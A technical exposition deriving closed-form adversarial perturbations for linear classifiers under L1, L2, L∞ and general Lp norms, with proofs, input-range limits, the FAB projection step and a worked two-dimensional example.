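# Adversarial examples for linear classifiers under L2 and L∞ perturbations: closed-form attacks and their geometry

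## Linear classifiers, norms and the two attack problems

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), shows a photograph of a pig with a faint pattern added. A person still sees a pig, but the classifier labels it an airliner. Random noise rarely has this effect, so *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) describes the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

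The worst-case attack is the one that does the most damage of all the small changes an attacker could make. For most models, nobody can find it exactly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers therefore search step by step, and that each search yields only an upper bound, since a smaller change than the one it finds may also work. Locus Lab's tutorial on attacks (2019) stresses that a weak search can make a fragile model look robust.

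Linear classifiers are among the few models whose worst-case perturbations are easy to compute exactly. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, point out that the elaborate attacks used in deep learning bring no gain for these models, because a one-step method already finds the exact worst case. Some other models also allow exact answers, but with more computation. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training examples, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) computes the smallest adversarial change by solving a series of optimisation problems rather than applying a formula. Many neural networks are linear within each of a vast number of small regions of the input space. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of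 robustness* (2019) notes that finding the smallest change is easy within any one region, but that there are far too many regions to check.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples for linear classifiers to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that spammers could evade linear spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" about a decade later, in work on deep networks.

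### The classifier and its score margin

A binary linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, and computes the score w·x + b. Here w is a list of d weights, w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and b is a constant called the bias. The classifier assigns x to class +1 if the score is positive and to class −1 if it is negative.

The inputs whose score is zero form the decision boundary. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a flat surface called a hyperplane. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so it determines the boundary's orientation. Changing the bias shifts the boundary without turning it.

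Let y be the true label, +1 or −1. The score margin is

m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive when the classifier gets x right and negative when it gets x wrong. Now let the attacker add a perturbation δ, a list of d changes, one for each coordinate. The new score margin is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = m + y(w·δ).

The perturbation δ changes the score margin only through the term y(w·δ), which contains neither x nor b. A given δ therefore changes the margin by the same amount for every input with the same label. Neural networks do not in general have this property, which is much of the reason they are hard to attack.

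The score margin m depends on the scale of w and b, so it does not measure distance to the boundary. Doubling both w and b doubles m but leaves the boundary and every prediction unchanged. Dividing m by some measure of the size of w gives a distance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses "margin" for this distance at the training point nearest the boundary, so readers need to check which quantity the word refers to in each paper.

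Definitions of a successful attack vary a little as well. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) requires the classifier's answer to change, while Scionis and colleagues require the answer to differ from the true label. For an input that the classifier gets right these amount to the same thing, and from here on m > 0. A perturbation that brings the input exactly to the boundary counts as a success. (Without this convention there would be no smallest successful perturbation, only a sequence of ever smaller ones.)

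With more than two classes, a linear model computes a score for each class, and the boundary between any two classes is a hyperplane whose weights are the difference between the two classes' weights. *Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020) shows that the inputs assigned to one class form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, while the inputs outside that class generally do not. With two classes, both sets are convex because each is one side of a single hyperplane.

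### Norms, their balls and their duals

"Small" needs a definition, and a norm supplies one: it assigns each perturbation a single non-negative size. Three norms do most of the work:

- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|, the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

All three are Lp norms, defined by ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1. As p grows, the largest coordinate dominates the sum, and L∞ is the limit. Papers on sparse attacks also use "L0", the number of coordinates that change. Despite the notation, L0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count.

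The norms differ in the shape of their unit balls, where a unit ball is the set of all perturbations of size at most 1. In the plane, the L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the L2 ball is a disc of radius 1, and the L∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square. In d dimensions, the diamond has 2d corners and the square becomes a cube with 2^d corners, while the L2 ball stays round.

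In high dimensions, the norms of a single perturbation can differ greatly. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image (d = 784) by 0.1 gives a perturbation with L∞ norm 0.1, L2 norm 2.8 and L1 norm 78.4. If only one pixel changes by 0.1, all three norms equal 0.1. An L∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows a faint change to every pixel, while an L1 limit of 0.1 caps the sum of the absolute changes across the whole image. Mądry and colleagues advise choosing the limit to suit the application, and no norm is correct on mathematical grounds alone.

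The attacker wants to know how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score. The dual norm answers this. For any norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of the weights is

‖w‖∗ = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ = 1.

Under an L∞ limit of 1, each coordinate can move by up to 1 independently of the others, so coordinate i changes the score by at most |wᵢ| and the total change is at most ‖w‖₁. Under an L1 limit of 1, the absolute changes across all coordinates sum to at most 1, so the score changes by at most the largest |wᵢ|, which is ‖w‖∞. L1 and L∞ are therefore dual to each other, while L2 is its own dual.

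Hölder's inequality covers the whole family at once. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p,

where p = 1 goes with q = ∞ and the reverse. Setting p = q = 2 gives the better-known Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For p strictly between 1 and ∞ the proof is short. Rescale w and δ so that ‖w‖q = ‖δ‖p = 1. Young's inequality, a standard fact about products of non-negative numbers, gives |wᵢδᵢ| ≤ |wᵢ|^q/q + |δᵢ|^p/p for each coordinate. Summing over the coordinates, the right-hand side comes to 1/q + 1/p, which is 1. Undoing the rescaling restores the two norms. For every w there is also some δ that turns the inequality into an equality, and so the dual of the Lp norm is exactly the Lq norm and not merely something smaller.

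The dual norm also explains why dimension matters. An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times d times the average absolute weight. If that average is 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the maximum shift is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 10 for 10,000 inputs, though each input still changes by at most 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to show that even a linear model can have adversarial examples, because many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the score. The argument alone does not show that high-dimensional linear classifiers must be fragile, because score margins may also grow with d and an attack succeeds only if the shift is at least as large as the margin.

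### Two ways to pose the attack

An attacker can fix the goal and economise on the change, or fix the change and do as much harm as possible. In the notation above, the smallest perturbation solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m + y(w·δ) ≤ 0,

and the fixed-budget attack solves

minimise m + y(w·δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Many papers state the fixed-budget problem as maximising the model's training loss. For a linear classifier, the δ that lowers the score margin most also raises the loss most, provided the loss falls as the margin rises, as the usual classification losses do. Adversarial training, which fits a model to worst-case inputs, uses this loss-based form of the problem.

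For neural networks, the two problems lead to different algorithms. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of attack methods, calls the smallest-perturbation problem the more complex one. The attacker must find a misclassified input while also shrinking the change, and gradient descent cannot directly handle the requirement that the input be misclassified. Chan presents the problems as equivalent when their parameters are matched, and for a linear classifier one can prove a more specific result.

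Suppose w is not zero, and let v be a perturbation of norm 1 that makes y(w·v) as low as possible. Reversing the sign of a perturbation leaves its norm alone, so the definition of the dual norm gives y(w·v) = −‖w‖∗. Now take any perturbation δ of norm t. It can lower the score margin by at most t‖w‖∗, hence

m + y(w·δ) ≥ m − t‖w‖∗,

and δ = tv achieves equality. For the fixed-budget attack, the right-hand side is lowest when t is as large as the rules allow, so the answer is εv. For the smallest perturbation, the right-hand side has to come down to zero, which first happens at t = m/‖w‖∗, and the answer is that multiple of v. Both attacks point along v and differ only in length. When several choices of v tie, as can happen with balls that have flat sides, each of them serves for both problems.

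*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance from x to the boundary as the radius of the smallest ball around x that meets it. In two dimensions, this ball is a diamond, disc or square that grows around x until it first touches the boundary, and the point of contact gives the smallest perturbation. For the fixed-budget attack, the ball stays at radius ε and a line parallel to the boundary slides across it, towards lower score margins. The last point the line touches before leaving the ball gives the attack. Contact occurs at the same place on the ball in both constructions because the line keeps its slope and the ball keeps its shape.

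A fixed-budget attack therefore succeeds exactly when ε is at least the size of the smallest perturbation. Scionis and colleagues use this relation to evaluate models in general. They define robust accuracy at budget ε as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε, and compute it as the share whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. A list of smallest perturbation sizes gives robust accuracy at every budget. The list can be exact for a linear classifier, but it contains estimates for a neural network.

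These results assume that the attacker may move x anywhere. Real inputs often have limits; a pixel, for example, cannot be darker than black. When such limits bind, the attacker may be unable to change some coordinates as v requires, and the shared direction can fail. The results still apply without change whenever the perturbed input stays within its permitted range.

### A running example

A classifier with two inputs is enough to display most of the geometry. Let

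w = (4, −3), b = 0, x = (2, 1), y = +1.

The score is 4·2 − 3·1 = 5, so the classifier is right and m = 5. The boundary is the line 4z₁ = 3z₂, which passes through the origin and rises with slope 4/3, and x lies below it and to the right. The weights have a different size in each norm, and the attacker's limit determines which size counts:

| Norm that limits δ | Unit ball in the plane | Dual norm | Dual norm of w = (4, −3) |
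|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | disc | L2 | √(16 + 9) = 5 |
| L∞ | square | L1 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| L1 | diamond | L∞ | max(4, 3) = 4 |

The values of m and ‖w‖₂ both equal 5 by coincidence. Doubling w to (8, −6) would double m and all three norms of w, so their ratios would stay the same.

Hölder's inequality can be loose for an arbitrary perturbation. For example, δ = (1, 1) changes the score by w·δ = 4 − 3 = 1, because the contributions of the two coordinates partly cancel when the weights have opposite signs. The inequality gives much larger upper bounds on the change: 7 from the L∞ norm of δ, which is 1, about 7.07 from its L2 norm, √2, and 8 from its L1 norm, 2. The perturbation also raises the score margin from 5 to 6, whereas the attacker needs to lower it.

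"Continuity of the attack" can refer to the input or to the weights. In the example, continuity in the input concerns whether the attack moves only a little when x moves a little and w = (4, −3) stays fixed. Continuity in the weights concerns whether the attack moves only a little when x = (2, 1) stays fixed and w changes a little, as it would in a step of training.

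## Proofs of the smallest perturbation in each norm

The smallest perturbation and the fixed-budget attack both point in the direction of a perturbation v of norm 1 that lowers the score margin the most. Every Lp norm has an explicit formula for v, from which the distance to the boundary and both attacks follow in a line or two.

### The distance to the boundary

For any norm, if w is not zero and m > 0, the smallest perturbation has size

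m / ‖w‖∗.

No perturbation with norm below m/‖w‖∗ can reach the boundary, because reaching it requires |w·δ| ≥ m, and |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖∗‖δ‖. This upper bound is Hölder's inequality for the Lp norms, and for any other norm it follows from the definition of the dual norm. Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, calls the general form the generalised Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

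Now let u be a perturbation of norm 1 with w·u = ‖w‖∗. At least one exists, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. Take

δ = −y (m/‖w‖∗) u.

The perturbation δ has size m/‖w‖∗. Since y² = 1, the new score margin is m − (m/‖w‖∗)(w·u) = m − m = 0, so x + δ lies on the boundary and the lower bound is exact. In the earlier notation, v = −yu, so the label only determines whether the attacker moves along u or −u.

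The formula is older than research on adversarial examples. Melachrinoudis (1997), in *An analytical solution to the minimum Lp-norm of a hyperplane*, looked for the smallest Lp norm on a hyperplane, which is the same problem with x at the origin. Mangasarian (1997; journal version 1999), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. According to Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, Mangasarian seems to have been the first to use the distance formula explicitly in linear classification.

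Mangasarian wanted to find the plane with the smallest total distance to the points it misclassifies, not to study attacks. Earlier methods had minimised rough substitutes for distance. If w and b are rescaled so that ‖w‖∗ = 1, the distance from a point to the plane is the absolute value of its score. This constraint makes the optimisation difficult because the weights that satisfy it form the surface of a ball, which is not a convex set. For L1 distances, the dual norm is L∞, so the surface is that of a cube with 2d flat faces, and solving one linear program per face finds the best plane. For every other Lp norm, a related decision problem is NP-complete. Under L∞ distances, for example, the surface is a diamond with 2^d faces, and Audet and colleagues add a binary variable for the sign of each weight.

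The same formula gives the width of the gap that a support vector machine leaves between two classes. The gap lies between two planes parallel to the boundary, where the score is +1 and −1. Each plane is 1/‖w‖∗ from the boundary, so the gap is 2/‖w‖∗ wide, as Mangasarian notes for the Lp norms. A wide gap therefore requires a small ‖w‖₂ in Euclidean distance and a small ‖w‖₁ in L∞ distance.

### The attack under L2, L∞ and L1

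The remaining task is to find u for each norm. Under L2, split any perturbation into a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to w·δ, but by Pythagoras's theorem it makes δ longer. The attacker should therefore drop it and move straight along w. The perturbation u = w/‖w‖₂ has length 1 and gives w·u = ‖w‖₂²/‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₂, as required. Substituting it into the general formula gives

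δ = −y m w / ‖w‖₂².

Each coordinate changes in proportion to its weight. The norm of w appears squared because dividing by it once scales w to length 1, and dividing by it again converts the score margin into a distance.

Under L∞, every coordinate can move by the full amount at no extra cost, so all of them should move equally far, each in the direction that lowers the score margin. Let sign(w) be the list with +1 for each positive weight, −1 for each negative weight and 0 for each zero weight. Its L∞ norm is 1, and w·sign(w) = Σ|wᵢ| = ‖w‖₁, so u = sign(w) and

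δ = −y m sign(w) / ‖w‖₁.

Every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by the same distance, however small the weight. Coordinates with zero weight don't move in this formula, but the attacker could move them by any amount up to the same limit because they don't affect the score.

Under L1, every unit of change costs the same, so the whole change should go to a coordinate where |wᵢ| is largest. Call that coordinate k. Then

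δₖ = −y m / wₖ, and every other δᵢ = 0.

This perturbation has size m/|wₖ| = m/‖w‖∞. If several coordinates tie for the largest absolute weight, the attacker can change any one of them or divide the change among them.

### Every norm between L1 and L∞

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof of Hölder's inequality also shows how to reach equality. With w and δ rescaled to norm 1, the two sides of Young's inequality are equal for coordinate i exactly when |δᵢ|^p = |wᵢ|^q. Solving for the change gives |δᵢ| = |wᵢ|^(q/p), and because 1/p + 1/q = 1, the exponent q/p equals q − 1. To make the contributions add up rather than cancel, each δᵢ also needs the same sign as its weight. Undoing the rescaling of w leads to

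uᵢ = sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖q^(q−1).

Both required properties are easy to check. Multiplying by wᵢ and summing gives

w·u = Σ|wᵢ|^q / ‖w‖q^(q−1) = ‖w‖q^q / ‖w‖q^(q−1) = ‖w‖q.

For the norm of u, raise each coordinate to the power p. Since p(q − 1) = q, the sum is

Σ|uᵢ|^p = Σ|wᵢ|^q / ‖w‖q^q = 1.

Multiplying u by −y m/‖w‖q gives the smallest perturbation:

δᵢ = −y m sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖q^q.

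The exponent q − 1 controls how strongly the attack favours coordinates with large weights. At p = 2 it equals 1, and the formula reduces to the L2 attack. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0. Every non-zero weight raised to a power near 0 is close to 1, so in the limit only the signs matter and the L∞ attack appears. As p falls towards 1, q grows without bound. The ratio of the change at coordinate i to the change at the coordinate with the largest weight is (|wᵢ|/|wₖ|)^(q−1), which shrinks to zero whenever |wᵢ| < |wₖ|. All the change ends up on the largest weight, as under L1. (If several weights tie for largest, this limit divides the change equally among them.)

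A single description covers these norms and all others. Plastria, De Bruyne and Carrizosa (2007), in *Alternating local search based VNS for linear classification*, state the distance formula for an arbitrary norm and use a standard fact about subgradients of the dual norm. A subgradient of a convex function is a slope of a line or plane that touches the function at one point and never rises above it. Where the function is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient, while at a kink there are several. If g is a subgradient of the dual norm at w, then for every z

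‖z‖∗ ≥ ‖w‖∗ + g·(z − w).

Setting z = 0 gives g·w ≥ ‖w‖∗, and setting z = 2w gives g·w ≤ ‖w‖∗, so g·w = ‖w‖∗. The inequality then simplifies to ‖z‖∗ ≥ g·z for every z. In a finite-dimensional space, the dual of the dual norm is the original norm, so ‖g‖ is at most 1. It can't be less than 1, since g·w = ‖w‖∗ would then violate the generalised Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence g has both properties required of u.

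One can therefore find the attack for any norm by differentiating the dual norm with respect to the weights. The gradient of ‖w‖₂ is w/‖w‖₂, and the gradient of ‖w‖₁ is sign(w) wherever no weight is zero.

### The running example solved

The running example has w = (4, −3), x = (2, 1), y = +1 and m = 5. Lowering the first coordinate or raising the second reduces m. The table includes two intermediate norms, L1.5 and L3, to show how the way the perturbation is divided between the coordinates changes with p.

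| Norm that measures δ | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | δ | x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 1.25 | (−1.25, 0) | (0.75, 1) |
| L1.5 | 4.498 | 1.112 | (−0.879, 0.495) | (1.121, 1.495) |
| L2 | 5 | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| L3 | 5.584 | 0.895 | (−0.758, 0.656) | (1.242, 1.656) |
| L∞ | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | (−0.714, 0.714) | (1.286, 1.714) |

To land on the boundary, a perturbation must change the score by −5. The three main attacks do so:

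- L2: 4(−0.8) − 3(0.6) = −3.2 − 1.8 = −5.
- L∞: 4(−5/7) − 3(5/7) = −20/7 − 15/7 = −5.
- L1: 4(−1.25) − 3(0) = −5.

For L3, the dual exponent is q = 1.5, so the coordinates change in proportion to the square roots of the weights, 2 and 1.732. For L1.5, the dual exponent is q = 3, so they change in proportion to the squares of the weights, 16 and 9. The five landing points are different points on the line 4z₁ = 3z₂.

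The distances fall from 1.25 to 0.714 because the norms measure the same perturbation differently, so a lower number does not mean a stronger attack. Each attack is smallest only in its own norm. The L∞ attack has an L2 length of about 1.010, compared with 1 for the L2 attack, and the L2 attack has an L∞ size of 0.8, compared with 0.714 for the L∞ attack.

### The attack with a fixed budget

With a budget ε, the attacker uses the same direction and spends everything. The perturbation is −yεu, which gives

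- L2: δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂.
- L∞: δ = −yε sign(w).
- L1: δₖ = −yε sign(wₖ) on a coordinate with the largest weight, and zero elsewhere.

For other values of p, each δᵢ is −yε times the uᵢ above. In every case the score margin that remains is

m − ε‖w‖∗.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) states this result for classifiers with no bias, as the first step of a proof about how well adversarially trained models generalise. The formula also holds with a bias, because the bias does not affect how far δ moves the margin.

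The fixed-budget formulas do not contain m, so an attacker who knows the weights and the label can compute the perturbation without seeing the input. The same perturbation is the worst one for every input with that label. In the running example, the margin is 5. With ε = 0.5, the L2 attack (−0.4, 0.3) lowers it to 2.5, the L∞ attack (−0.5, 0.5) lowers it to 1.5, and the L1 attack (−0.5, 0) lowers it to 3. None of them changes the classifier's answer, because the budget is smaller than every distance in the table.

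The distance formula extends to a linear model with more than two classes. The attacker computes the distance to the hyperplane between the true class and each other class, and takes the smallest. This requires computing one dual norm per competing class.

The formula is less helpful when a defender picks a linear classifier at random for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, show that a common gradient-based attack can fail against this defence even when a successful perturbation exists. The attack follows the gradient of the average loss, so it effectively targets a classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights and may not match those of any member.

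Consider two classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), chosen with equal probability, and an input with y = +1 and a score margin of 1 on both. With an L2 budget of 1, the perturbation (−1, 0) brings the input to the boundary of the first classifier and succeeds half the time. Using the direction of the averaged weights instead gives (−0.707, −0.707), which lowers each margin by only 0.707 and never succeeds. Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative takes the classifiers one at a time. For each, it builds a new candidate of norm ε from the current perturbation and the closed-form u, which they credit to Melachrinoudis, and keeps the candidate if the expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers that all get the original input right, this method finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists.

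### Inputs with upper and lower limits

The proofs so far assume that the attacker can move x anywhere. If an image's pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.05 can darken by only 0.05, whatever the budget. Let rᵢ be the farthest that coordinate i can move in the direction that lowers the score margin. When ywᵢ is positive, lowering xᵢ lowers the margin, so rᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its lower limit, and when ywᵢ is negative, rᵢ is the distance to its upper limit.

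The attacker never gains by moving a coordinate the other way. Cancelling such a move would lower the score margin and would not make the perturbation any larger. One can therefore ignore the signs and work with the amounts tᵢ = |δᵢ|. The smallest perturbation minimises ‖t‖ subject to

Σ|wᵢ|tᵢ ≥ m and 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ rᵢ.

Coordinates with zero weight stay where they are.

**L∞.** With a budget of ε, each coordinate can move by at most ε and at most rᵢ, and no coordinate's choice restricts another's. The best attack moves each one by the lesser of the two:

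tᵢ = min(ε, rᵢ).

To find the smallest perturbation, imagine ε rising from zero. The score margin falls at first at a rate of ‖w‖₁, because every coordinate with non-zero weight is moving. When ε reaches some rᵢ, that coordinate stops and the rate drops by |wᵢ|. The attack succeeds when the total fall reaches m. If S is the set of coordinates that have stopped by then,

ε = (m − Σ_S |wᵢ|rᵢ) / Σ_rest |wᵢ|,

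where the first sum runs over S and the second over the remaining coordinates. The numerator is the part of the score margin that the stopped coordinates have not removed. If S is empty, the formula reduces to m/‖w‖₁.

**L2.** Here the smallest perturbation is a multiple of w with each coordinate cut off at its limit:

tᵢ = min(λ|wᵢ|, rᵢ),

for the number λ that makes Σ|wᵢ|tᵢ equal m. To prove this, consider the quantity

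½Σtᵢ² − λ(Σ|wᵢ|tᵢ − m).

Each tᵢ contributes ½tᵢ² − λ|wᵢ|tᵢ, a parabola with its lowest point at λ|wᵢ|. Within the permitted range from 0 to rᵢ, it is lowest at λ|wᵢ| if that point is in range and at rᵢ otherwise. The cut-off multiple therefore minimises the whole quantity over all permitted t. For any other permitted t′ that reaches the boundary, the bracket is zero or positive, so the quantity is at most half the squared length of t′. For the cut-off multiple, the bracket is zero, so the quantity equals half the multiple's squared length. Therefore t′ cannot be shorter than the cut-off multiple.

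With S again standing for the coordinates at their limits,

λ = (m − Σ_S |wᵢ|rᵢ) / Σ_rest wᵢ².

When no limit binds, λ = m/‖w‖₂², as in the ordinary L2 attack. For a fixed L2 budget ε, the attacker uses the same cut-off multiple of w but raises λ until the perturbation's length reaches ε or every coordinate with non-zero weight reaches its limit. If another permitted perturbation within the budget lowered the score margin further, the attacker could shrink it slightly and match the cut-off multiple's reduction with a shorter perturbation, which the proof above rules out.

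Under the L1 norm, a unit of change affects the score most in the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The attacker therefore moves that coordinate to its limit, then the one with the next largest absolute weight, and so on until the score margin is zero.

To use either formula containing S, the attacker must know which coordinates have reached their limits. Sorting finds this set without trying every possible one, which would take far too long. Coordinates reach their limits in order of rᵢ under L∞ and in order of rᵢ/|wᵢ| under L2, where coordinate i stops when λ reaches that ratio. The attacker sorts the coordinates, adds them to S one at a time while updating the two sums, and stops when the resulting ε or λ is smaller than the value at which the next coordinate would stop. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows in proportion to d log d. Croce and Hein's *Minimally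 distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives this running time for L1, L2 and L∞ and credits the proof to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017).

### The running example with a limit

Suppose the first coordinate of x = (2, 1) can fall by at most 0.4, while the second can rise by any amount. The unrestricted L2 and L∞ attacks both exceed this limit because they lower the first coordinate by 0.8 and 0.714, respectively.

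Under L∞, the first coordinate reaches its limit at ε = 0.4, when the score margin has fallen by 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 of the required 5. The first coordinate contributes 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in total, so the second must rise by 3.4/3 ≈ 1.133 to remove the remaining 3.4. Under L2, the first coordinate reaches its limit at λ = 0.1, when the margin has fallen by only 2.5. With that coordinate fixed, λ must reach 3.4/9 ≈ 0.378, and the second coordinate again rises by 3 × 0.378 ≈ 1.133.

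The smallest perturbation is δ = (−0.4, 1.133) in both norms. Its L∞ size is 1.133, compared with 0.714 without the limit, and its L2 size is 1.202, compared with 1 without the limit. The new input is (1.6, 2.133), which lies on the boundary because 4 × 1.6 = 3 × 2.133 = 6.4. The two attacks give the same result because, once one coordinate is at its limit, only one value of the other puts the input on the boundary. With three or more coordinates, the results would usually differ.

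A simpler method is to compute the unrestricted attack and then clip it to the permitted range, but the result can fall short of the boundary. In the example, clipping turns the L2 attack into (−0.4, 0.6), which leaves a score margin of 1.6, and the L∞ attack into (−0.4, 0.714), which leaves a margin of 1.257. Both fall short because clipping reduces the change in the first coordinate without increasing the change in the second to compensate.

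For a fixed budget, cutting back gives the best attack under L∞, because that attack moves each coordinate by the lesser of ε and rᵢ. Under L2, cutting back can leave part of the budget unused. With ε = 1, the cut-back attack has length 0.721 and lowers the score margin to 1.6. The best L2 attack uses the rest of the budget to raise the second coordinate by 0.917, which lowers the margin to 0.65.

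The limits can also make the boundary unreachable. If the second coordinate could rise by only 1, the attacker could lower the score margin by at most 1.6 + 3 = 4.6, and the classifier would label every permitted input correctly. In general, the boundary is unreachable when Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ is less than m, and the input is then robust at every budget. Without limits, this can happen only if w is zero.

### The projection step in the FAB attack

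Croce and Hein derived their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, from this restricted problem. FAB searches for small adversarial perturbations for neural networks, whose decision boundaries are curved. At each step, it replaces the boundary between the true class and each other class with a hyperplane that approximates it near the current point. It then uses the distance formula, with differences of gradients in place of w, to pick the nearest hyperplane. This choice ignores the limits on the inputs, so it may not be the hyperplane that the attacker can reach with the smallest perturbation within those limits.

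FAB next solves the restricted problem twice, once from the current point and once from the original input. It takes a weighted average of the two solutions, then overshoots slightly to help the search cross the true boundary. Both solutions lie on the hyperplane and within the limits, and these sets are convex, so the average satisfies every constraint before the overshoot. The solution from the original input keeps the search from drifting further from that input than necessary. It gets less weight when the current point is close to the hyperplane, where the approximation is most reliable. If no permitted point lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves to the corner of the permitted range closest to it. DeepFool, an earlier attack that also uses flat approximations, ignores the limits when it projects and clips the result afterwards.

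For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximating hyperplane is the boundary itself. FAB starts at the original input, so its two solutions are the same point. Without the overshoot, it finds the smallest perturbation in one step.

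## Proofs about where on the ball the attack lands

The smallest perturbation moves x to the point where a norm ball growing around x first touches the decision boundary. The closed forms give this contact point for any weights. The difference between the norms is easiest to see by working backward from a point on the ball to all the weights that have it as their contact point.

A point u on the surface of the unit ball is a contact point for w when w·u = ‖w‖∗, the maximum of w·u over the ball. The attack points along u or −u, depending on the label. Norm balls are symmetric about the origin, so the proofs below use u for either label.

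### Points on a sphere and corners of a cube

On the L2 sphere, each point is the contact point for only one direction of w. Suppose ‖u‖₂ = 1 and w·u = ‖w‖₂. Expanding the square gives

‖w − ‖w‖₂u‖₂² = ‖w‖₂² − 2‖w‖₂(w·u) + ‖w‖₂² = 0,

so w = ‖w‖₂u. Two weight vectors share an L2 attack direction only if one is a positive multiple of the other. Every point u on the sphere is also the contact point for some weights, since w = u works. As w ranges over all directions, the attack ranges over the whole sphere.

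Now let s be a corner of the L∞ cube, with every sᵢ equal to +1 or −1. Then

w·s = Σsᵢwᵢ ≤ Σ|wᵢ| = ‖w‖₁,

and the two sides are equal exactly when every non-zero wᵢ has the same sign as sᵢ. The corner s is therefore the contact point for every w with that pattern of signs. These weights fill an orthant, which is the d-dimensional version of a quadrant. The space has 2^d orthants and the cube has 2^d corners, one for each orthant. When no weight is zero, the L∞ attack has only 2^d possible directions, although for d = 784 that is still about 10^236.

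In the running example, w = (4, −3) and the L∞ attack points along (−1, 1). Changing the weights to (40, −0.3) doesn't change that direction because the weights keep the same signs. The L2 attack turns from (−0.8, 0.6) to about (−1, 0.0075), which is almost horizontal.

An attacker who knows only the signs of the weights can compute the fixed-budget L∞ attack exactly. The L2 attack also requires the ratios between the weights. The signs alone are not enough to determine how large a budget is necessary, because the smallest L∞ perturbation has size m/‖w‖₁.

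The L1 diamond also has corners, but only 2d of them. The corner with +1 in coordinate k and 0 elsewhere is the contact point for every w in which wₖ is positive and no other weight has a larger absolute value. In the plane, these weight vectors fill a quarter of all directions, centred on the horizontal or vertical axis, whereas for the square the axes are the boundaries between the directions that belong to different corners.

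The same contact points appear in steepest descent, a family of training methods. Each update is the step of a given norm that most lowers a linear approximation to a function, which is the fixed-budget attack with the function's gradient in place of yw. As *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* explains, the step runs against the gradient under L2, against the signs of the gradient under L∞, and along the single coordinate with the largest gradient under L1.

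### Zero weights and ties

If k weights are zero, the L∞ attack is no longer unique. Each term wᵢuᵢ is at most |wᵢ| when |uᵢ| ≤ 1, so w·u equals ‖w‖₁ only if every term reaches its maximum. This requires uᵢ = sign(wᵢ) wherever wᵢ is non-zero, but the k coordinates with zero weight can take any value from −1 to 1. The best perturbations therefore form a k-dimensional face of the cube, which is an edge for k = 1 and a square for k = 2.

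The convention sign(0) = 0 sets the free coordinates to zero, which picks the centre of the face. This point has the smallest L2 norm of all the tied perturbations, because moving a coordinate that doesn't affect the score only adds length. The formula then has 3^d − 1 possible outputs, one for each pattern of plus, minus and zero except all zeros. In the plane, the eight outputs are the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its edges.

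For example, let w = (4, 0) and keep b = 0 and x = (2, 1). The score is 8 and the boundary is the vertical line z₁ = 0, so the L∞ distance is 2. When the square around x reaches the boundary, its whole left edge, from (0, −1) to (0, 3), lies on it. Every point on that edge is a smallest perturbation of x, and the sign formula picks (0, 1), directly to the left of x.

Some trained classifiers have weights that are exactly zero. If a pixel is black (value 0) in every training image, the loss does not depend on that pixel's weight, so gradient descent leaves the weight at zero if it started there.

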